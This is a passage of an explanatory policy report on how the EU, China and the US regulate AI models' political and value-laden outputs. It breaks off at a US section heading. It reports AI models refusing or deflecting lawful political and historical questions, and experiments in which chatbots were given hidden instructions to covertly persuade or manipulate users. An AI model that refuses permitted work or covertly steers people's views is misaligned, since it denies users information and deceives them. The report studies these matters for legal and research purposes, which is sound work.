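The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has separate duties under Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not anyone builds a hiring assistant on the model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, and most of the relevant companies have signed it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter as independent experts for the Commission. Signing and following the Code does not conclusively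 prove compliance with the Act.

Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of human control over a model.
- Large-scale cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of people.

For other risks, a company first lists those that could stem from its model and be systemic. It considers five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination and democratic processes, and risks from hateful, radicalising or false content. The company then analyses the listed risks to decide which are systemic, and only those go on to full analysis.

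To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. It is hard to show that discrimination meets the first condition, since small, old models can discriminate too. The Code names discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental rights among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a company must consider them, but it could do so honestly and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

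Signatories may release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. For the four specified risks, they must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, they may use different criteria where such tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility is realistic because nobody has a capability scale that shows when a model becomes too discriminatory, but it makes the release decision harder for outsiders to check.

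The most useful part of the Code for value-laden outputs concerns reporting. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report, which includes a specification of how it intends the model to behave. The specification must:

- State the principles the model should follow.
- Explain how the model should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions.
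- List the topics on which it should refuse instructions.
- Provide the system prompt.

A company can report its model's principles by linking to a published document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If it wants the model to describe the range of views on abortion but refuse requests for abortion drugs, it would have to report both. The AI Office could then compare the report with the model's behaviour. The Code does not require the principles to be neutral or sensible. It applies to the model's provider, not to a business, such as a clinic chain, that adds its own system prompt. The public may not see the report, because companies must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

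### The dispute over fundamental rights in the Code

The Code's treatment of fundamental rights was controversial. The third draft, published in March 2025, put discrimination and similar risks in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. It argued that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by requiring a causal link between a risk and the capabilities of the most advanced models.

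Civil society groups added in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that the draft included fundamental rights only for information, and that this made the Code unfit as a model for future standards. They also cited a press report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern" about the draft.

The drafters answered that such risks arise mostly downstream, in the products that other companies build on a model. This is partly right. A leaning in a base model harms no applicant until somebody uses the model to choose applicants, and at that point Articles 9 and 10 apply to the hiring system. The argument is weaker for opinions. Bladon and Bent's results for Qwen suggest that a developer's post-training can shift a model's answers a long way. Every product built on the model may inherit the shift, but most of those products will never be high-risk, so their providers will have no Article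 9 duty to look for it.

Advocates of free expression had the opposite fear, that requiring companies to reduce every risk of "false" or "radicalising" content could suppress lawful speech without any law prohibiting it. The easiest way for a company to comply is to refuse to discuss a subject, and a regulator is more likely to notice a harmful answer than a missing one. The legality test was designed to catch restrictions of this kind, but it is awkward to apply when a private company imposes them as a precaution.

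Civil society groups wanted fundamental rights added to the four specified risks. The final text does not add them, but it requires companies to draw on them when compiling their lists of risks, whereas the third draft only offered them for potential consideration. The list of examples includes freedom of expression, so a company should treat excessive refusal as a possible risk as well as a remedy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this arrangement as four risks that providers must always assess and others that they are expected to identify. The value of the second part depends on whether anyone checks the companies' reasoning.

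### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to check it since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. It may demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those are not enough.

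The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers.

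Since then, much of the Commission's public attention has gone to incidents involving AI agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesperson who warned on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

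None of these accounts mentions a question about discrimination, free expression or political refusals. The Office may have asked one, since the full requests are not public, and a new regulator would naturally begin with a hack. Still, a company deciding how much effort to put into its analysis of fundamental rights has seen little public sign that the Office will examine that analysis closely. An open letter that Uuk describes makes a related complaint, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs more capacity to verify them. Critics of the third draft can now press the point from within the Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act. On 16 November, the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch as one of its two chairs.

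### Standards, and who should write them

For high-risk systems, much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow them. But once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which gives most providers a strong reason to follow it.

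Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI was ready by October 2026. On 19 October the Commission announced the reference to EN 18286, on quality management, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* calls the first such standard. ETUC reports that an earlier draft failed its first vote in January after drawing 1,288 comments. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it does not settle what counts as bias or acceptable risk.

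The drafts on those questions were further behind. In February 2026, the draft on risk management was with the Commission for review before public consultation. It covers fundamental rights and sets out methods for deciding whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. The drafts on bias and data quality were due to reach the Commission by 15 June.

The draft standard on bias covers only bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. It will help a provider find out that its hiring assistant accidentally marks down women in headscarves, but it will not cover a model that a company has deliberately given a political leaning. This limit makes sense for engineers, who need a specification to compare the system with, but it excludes the case that worries many people most. Discrimination law, by contrast, can apply whether or not anyone meant to discriminate.

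Some critics argue that a technical committee should not settle questions about rights, because its members are unelected, many work for industry, and the public can't follow their discussions. In 2025 a complainant sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must respect the rule of law, including transparency and rights of participation. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry. She noted that the Commission had refused to share the committee's minutes widely "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons". On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

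Defenders reply that the Commission makes the final decision. It reviews drafts, decides whether to publish a standard's reference, and may write its own "common specifications" if a standard does not adequately address fundamental rights. Trade unions and consumer groups take part as well as companies. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it does to include different groups. The Court of Justice has also held, in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. That ruling, though, concerned finished standards, which exist only after the committee has made its choices.

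The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Specialists are well placed to specify how many paired applications a test needs or how to record the results, but they have no special authority to decide how many women in headscarves a hiring system may wrongly rank lower. If the standard sets that number, a committee will have made a decision about rights that most voters will never hear of. If it sets only a method, each provider will choose its own number and record it in a risk file that applicants are unlikely to see.

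## Staying clear of unlawful manipulation of opinion

The provider of a high-risk system may leave in place any risk it judges acceptable, but Article 5 of the AI Act bans a few practices outright, whatever class a system belongs to. It therefore also covers the example assistant in ordinary chat. Points (a) and (b) of Article 5(1) ban certain forms of manipulation. A company that violates them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

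Suppose an AI assistant's maker wants a yes vote in an upcoming referendum on legalising abortion. It could slant the assistant's everyday answers slightly towards legalisation, build a campaign bot that argues for it openly, or have a companion persona ask lonely users to vote yes. The Act's definition of manipulation is narrower than the everyday one, which most people would apply to at least the last of these.

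### What the two bans require

Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who markets or uses an AI system, but only if all of these elements are present:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The technique aims to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
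- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025, add that a plausible causal chain must connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation does not require intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments extended the ban to systems that merely have a distorting effect. A model might learn to manipulate from its training data or from raters who rewarded such behaviour. The guidelines make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. A chatbot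 provider's defence may therefore depend on the safeguards, tests and user information it had in place before release.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. As in point (a), the conditions of material distortion and significant harm also apply. Point (b) does not require proof of an impaired decision, because the guidelines assume that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves. Extreme poverty counts as a vulnerability, and temporary unemployment may. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it, but a company that exploits it may still break point (a).

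The guidelines treat interference with how people form opinions as part of the impairment under point (a), but the Act also requires a decision, such as a vote. A change of opinion alone, such as feeling slightly warmer towards legalisation, is not enough.

### Lawful persuasion

Under the guidelines, authorities should read the bans narrowly, and lawful persuasion falls outside them. A persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but should be open about the system's aims, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to weigh it. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses, but the ban also covers techniques that people notice and still cannot resist.

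A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Under the guidelines, ordinary chatbot errors may not qualify if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but this allowance does not extend to systems used in sensitive settings, such as elections. The guidelines also borrow from EU consumer law the principle that accurate information may be misleading because of how a trader presents it.

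Whether a system is lawful does not depend on how persuasive it is, except that the guidelines require a substantial influence for the distortion element. An honest argument is lawful persuasion even if it changes a million votes, but a covert technique that changes very few people's behaviour might be illegal if it harms them badly enough.

### How far conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In trials with 76,977 British adults, the researchers instructed 19 models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated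 an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

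Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. A campaign could therefore remove the falsehoods without losing much influence, but it would still have to check what its bot leaves out. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of the study, warns that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

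The guidelines give highly persuasive messages tailored to personal data as an example of manipulation. Tailoring seems to make political messages only a little more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.43 points, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

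Some experiments come closer to actual decisions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes one in which 2,306 US citizens talked to a model advocating either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The conversations slightly strengthened support among people who already preferred the model's candidate, and had a larger effect on those who opposed that candidate. Experiments in Canada and Poland had similar results. In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they advocated candidates on the right, despite instructions to stick to facts. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, and they reported how they intended to vote, which may differ from how they voted.

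*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 14,779 British adults signed real petitions. Compared with a control conversation on a neutral topic, persuasive AI conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Attitude surveys may therefore be a poor way to assess manipulation under Article 5, which is about decisions, because a bot can get sympathetic people to act without changing their minds.

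### A chatbot with a secret instruction

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slanted chatbot in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used a custom chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

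Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, the covert arguments would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21. Four in ten people in the covert group saw no mention of basic income, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did see the arguments hardly changed their views either.

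This is less reassuring about a chatbot whose users raise the subject themselves than about one that has to wait for a chance to bring it up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the platform, but people would presumably ask about it more often before a referendum.

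Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Disclosure seems to weaken persuasion further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a model persuaded people less after they had read that it was biased against their party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that even a general warning before the conversation reduced persuasion.

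### Evaluating a model under the Code of Practice

Harmful manipulation, one of the Code of Practice's four specified risks, is broader than what Article 5 bans. It covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, even without the kind of harm that Article 5 requires.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the provider first writes scenarios of how the risk could arise. One scenario might be a foreign government using the model to run thousands of conversations before a referendum. The provider then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. According to the reference entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the provider cannot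 find qualified evaluators.

The Code does not prescribe a manipulation test. Google DeepMind has published a detailed one in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They gave the model a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative cues, and in another they told it not to deceive. The control group read cards with a similarly one-sided selection of information. The researchers counted the cues and measured changes in people's beliefs and in their willingness to act on them, including with money.

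The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but using more manipulative cues did not consistently make it more influential. A provider that only searches transcripts for cues could therefore miss a persuasive model, or worry about an ineffective one. Results also varied by subject and country, and none of the three countries is in the EU. Akbulut and colleagues could not test for significant harm, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that a provider also needs to estimate how often users will encounter persuasive content.

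### Three cases

This is how the referendum cases would probably fare under Article 5(1), taking the impaired decision from point (a).

| Element | Undisclosed lean | Open campaign bot | Persona and lonely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique or vulnerability | Arguable if deliberate or misleading | Fails if the bot is open and accurate | Technique holds; loneliness fails as a vulnerability |
| Material distortion | Probably fails | Fails for lawful persuasion, even with a large effect | Plausible but untested |
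| Impaired decision | Probably fails | Fails unless false claims mislead voters | Probably holds |
| Significant harm | Probably fails | Probably fails | Uncertain |

The undisclosed lean is easiest to defend if it arose by accident and the provider had tested for it. A deliberate lean is closer to manipulation, because users can't take account of an aim they don't know about. Even so, it would be hard to call an effect substantial if it were only as large as those Velez and colleagues measured, particularly as users can find the other side's arguments elsewhere.

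The campaign bot would probably change the most minds, but it is the least likely of the three to break Article 5, because a voter who knows that a campaign is speaking can discount what it says or leave. Its main weakness is inaccuracy. If a campaign knows that a large share of its bot's claims are false and keeps it running, the allowance for ordinary errors is unlikely to help, and the technique and impaired-decision elements might both be met. The EU's rules on political advertising apply separately, as will the high-risk duties under point 8(b) from December 2027.

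If the persona tells a lonely user that it will feel abandoned unless he votes yes, his loneliness does not bring him under the protection of point (b). His age might if he were 16 and lived in Austria, where he could vote but would still count as a child under the guidelines. This emotional pressure looks like a manipulative technique under point (a), and the guidelines cite the exploitation of emotional dependency as an example. None of the experiments tested a companion. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect among people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

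The harm element is the hardest to satisfy. The user may suffer psychologically from depending on the persona, but his vote did not cause that suffering. An authority could instead treat the dependence itself as the distorted behaviour, as the guidelines do with a companion app whose users become addicted and may harm themselves. The app could then be illegal even if it never mentioned politics.

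Courts will have to decide whether a manipulated vote can itself be a significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, refers "in particular" to physical, psychological and financial harm, so other kinds of harm could also count. The guidelines also mention damage to society and democracy, but mainly as something that compounds harm to individuals. A court that found the outcome of the referendum harmful would have to decide that legal abortion is a harm, which is the contested judgement the voters were asked to make. It could instead treat the loss of a free choice as the harm, but then the harm requirement would add almost nothing to the requirement that a decision be impaired. The narrow reading, under which a manipulated vote is not in itself a significant harm, therefore seems more likely. A provider would still be unwise to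 build a persona that pressures lonely people and rely on the harm requirement to keep it legal.

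## Meeting China's rules on political and cultural content

The EU's bans on manipulation depend on how a system influences people and what harm follows. China's rules also cover the content of an answer. If the example assistant tells a user in Shanghai that Taiwan is an independent country, the answer almost certainly breaks those rules, even if the argument is honest and the user is unconvinced.

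### What the Interim Measures require

Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services to uphold the core socialist values. The Communist Party lists twelve of these, including patriotism, harmony, freedom, democracy and the rule of law. The Measures do not explain how a chatbot should uphold them, but they do name content that a service must not produce. This includes content that:

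- Incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system.
- Endangers national security and interests, or harms the nation's image.
- Incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability.
- Promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity.
- Is false and harmful.

The same article requires companies to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health, from designing the algorithm to running the service. A hiring assistant that marked down women in headscarves could cause its maker legal trouble in China as well as in the EU.

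Under Article 9, a company is responsible as the producer of its model's output. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by retraining) and report to the authorities. Where other statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked by technical means.

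### Filing and registration

Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A public chatbot that discusses current affairs would normally fall into this category. The CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) describes a simpler route for applications that directly call a model somebody else has already filed, which register with the regulator's local branch. Once an application is live, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

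By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings up to the end of 2025, so companies completed about 500 in the first ten months of 2026, against 446 in all of 2025. One of the newest is a human-like interactive service, a type that has also had its own rules since July 2026.

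China defines a provider more broadly than the EU does. Its definition includes anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public, even through another company's programming interface. If the clinic chain offered the example assistant to patients in China, it would be a provider there, although it is only a deployer in the EU.

### The testing standard

The Measures do not specify how to carry out the security assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, explains how to do it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on that document, known as TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry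 of Public Security helped to draft the standard.

The State Administration for Market Regulation classifies the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration and testing, so a company preparing to file could hardly ignore it.

Both texts start from the same 31 risks, divided into five groups. Eight concern violations of the core socialist values and closely follow the Measures' list of banned content. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

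The company first checks its training data. It must not collect from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information, and it checks the data again after collection. It then filters all the data. At least 96% of items must be acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000 items, and at least 98% in an automated check of at least 10% of the data.

Next it builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly:

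- **Generated content:** at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 or more for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides what the remaining 870 are about.
- **Questions the model must refuse:** at least 500, with 20 or more for each of the 17 risks.
- **Questions the model must not refuse:** at least 500, with 20 or more on each of 13 subjects.

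The 2025 standard kept these numbers and added a requirement that the question banks cover every language and medium the service supports. It moved the question banks and the refusal percentages into an appendix marked "for reference", but kept the 90% pass rate for generated content in the main text. It dropped the 2024 rule that anyone building on another company's foundation model must use a filed one. TC260-003 required a company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal assessments to sign an in-house report.

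### One assessment, with numbers

Suppose the example assistant's maker runs the output tests on the Chinese version, using the minimum sample sizes. It finds a problem, retrains the model and tests again. The results below are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks come from the 2025 standard.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First round | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 938 (93.8%), pass | 929 (92.9%), pass |
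| The same, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 915 (91.5%), pass | 907 (90.7%), pass |
| Refusals of questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 291 (97.0%), pass | 283 (94.3%), fail |
| Refusals of questions it must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% | 24 (8.0%), fail | 13 (4.3%), pass |

The first version of the model refuses 24 of the 300 ordinary questions, and the limit is 15. Retraining fixes this, but the retrained model refuses only 283 dangerous questions, two short of the required 285. Failing any one test fails the whole output assessment, so the company needs a third version that better separates ordinary questions from dangerous ones. That version should also aim well below the limit on refusing ordinary questions, because a model with a true wrongful refusal rate of exactly 5% would fail about 43% of the time by chance, depending on which questions are drawn.

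The 90% pass rate is less lenient than it looks, because the test questions are written to expose a chatbot's faults and most users rarely ask such questions. A provider that passes must still remove, correct and report any bad answer that appears in public, including any of the 62 from the first round.

The company writes the questions and marks the answers, so it could make the test easy, but regulators also check models themselves. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited models for appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), the first stage of a 2026 clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products.

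### What a service may, and must, answer

Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The bank of questions that a model must not refuse covers 13 subjects: China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs (people the state honours for dying for the country), along with gender, age, occupation and health. So a model should be able to explain how the National People's Congress works, why families sweep graves at the Qingming festival, or why the Qing dynasty fell.

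The assistant can also discuss some painful history. The Party condemned the Cultural Revolution in a 1981 resolution, and an answer that keeps to that verdict should be safe. The rules don't name abortion among the political risks, so the assistant could probably survey the main views if asked whether it is wrong. A question about forced abortions under the one-child policy is riskier, because a frank answer might count as harming the nation's image.

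The limit on refusals stops a model from avoiding Chinese politics and history altogether, but the model can still refuse every question on one subject. If a company includes only 20 history questions in a bank of 500, a model that refuses all of them has an overall refusal rate of 4% and will probably pass if it refuses nothing else. Refusing two subjects of that size would raise the rate to 8%, which is over the limit.

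The limit on refusals does not protect critical answers either. An answer to a history question must also be free of the 31 risks, and the easiest way to meet both requirements is to give the official account. The standard does not define a refusal, so a polite reply that avoids the question may count as an answer.

### What Chinese models refuse, omit and repeat

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model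 described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology is unlikely to explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the difference, and the models they tested date from 2023 and early 2025. They also found that DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, a refusal that the standard would presumably count as a fault.

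A newer paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), better isolates the political trigger for refusals. It tests 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government between versions. Four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, refused 86% of the English requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23% and 0% respectively, so some of the caution about China is not specific to Chinese models.

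The Chinese models most often refused requests that involved organising. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that only criticised it. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media also targeted collective action more than criticism. But 42% is still a high refusal rate for criticism that involves no organising. When asked to classify such criticism, three of the models correctly labelled it as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so they could distinguish it from organising.

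A test that only counts refusals would rate a model as fairly open even if it often deflected political questions or omitted information. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers deflected the request, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An audit of DeepSeek, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), found few refusals but frequent omissions, and more vocabulary from official outlets such as the *People's Daily*.

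In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US Department of Commerce compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

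CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. On average, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The results are not comparable with the September scores. CAISI is also hardly impartial, since the commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Still, its finding that Chinese prompts produce more official framing does not depend on how the American models scored. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 contain no censorship results, so its figures are about a year old.

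### Weights or hosted service

Chinese services control content both through the model's training and through filters on their own websites. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gets whatever behaviour they contain, but not the website's filter. Some of Liu and colleagues' requests to Qwen returned an error from the platform's content inspection, and Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot erase a conversation after certain questions.

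The standard gives companies a reason to train the restrictions into the model, because the 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before any further processing. Tests of downloaded models suggest that companies do this. TechRepublic reports that CAISI found the political pattern in DeepSeek weights running locally. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek's R1 censored its answers across languages and passed this behaviour on to models distilled from it (trained on its answers). Pre-training may also contribute, because Chinese propaganda enters open training data too, according to Fortune (2026).

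Evidence conflicts on how easily developers can remove these restrictions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti 2026) describes a test in which the company CTGT distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The new model largely avoided the original's refusals and whitewashed answers on sensitive questions. However, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers have struggled to remove official framing from Chinese base models. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and training a new model on another's answers is different from modifying the original. Developers who download Chinese weights should assume the restrictions are present until their own tests show otherwise.

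### The official case and the objection

The stated aims of the Measures are the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the protection of citizens' rights, with equal emphasis on development and security. A reasonable argument for testing before release is that a popular chatbot can repeat the same harmful answer to millions of people before anyone corrects it. Most of the 31 risks, such as discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to EU regulators. Unlike the EU's Article 9, the standard also gives companies a numerical threshold for when they have done enough.

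The free-expression objection mainly concerns the political risks. A true statement can harm the nation's image, and neither the Measures nor the standard makes an exception for accuracy or public interest. Article 35 of China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but Article 51 forbids citizens to use their freedoms against the interests of the state, so the constitution offers little protection against a broad reading of these rules. Pan and Xu argue that the least informed people lose the most, because they ask a chatbot to learn about a subject and may not notice what is missing from the answers.

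Broad refusals may not serve the government well. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments often tolerate criticism because they learn from it about corruption and failed policies. A model that refuses to help citizens write such criticism cuts off some of that information. But companies have little reason to refuse less, since a forbidden answer can get a service suspended, while an unnecessary refusal can at most make them fail a test that they largely write themselves.

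Security is a strong reason to block incitement to violence but a much weaker reason to hide who Liu Xiaobo was. A defender of the rules could reply that his ideas threatened the political system and that the system keeps the country stable. That judgement is contested, and a service operating in China may not freely present the other side.

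## Meeting the US government's demand for neutral models

No US federal law prescribes what a public chatbot must answer about Taiwan or abortion, but the federal government can set terms for the AI it buys that it has not imposed on the whole market. To sell the example assistant to a federal agency, the company behind it may have to show that the assistant is politically neutral or at least disclose where it isn't, though some agencies don't accept disclosure as a substitute for neutrality.

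### Two principles and an exception

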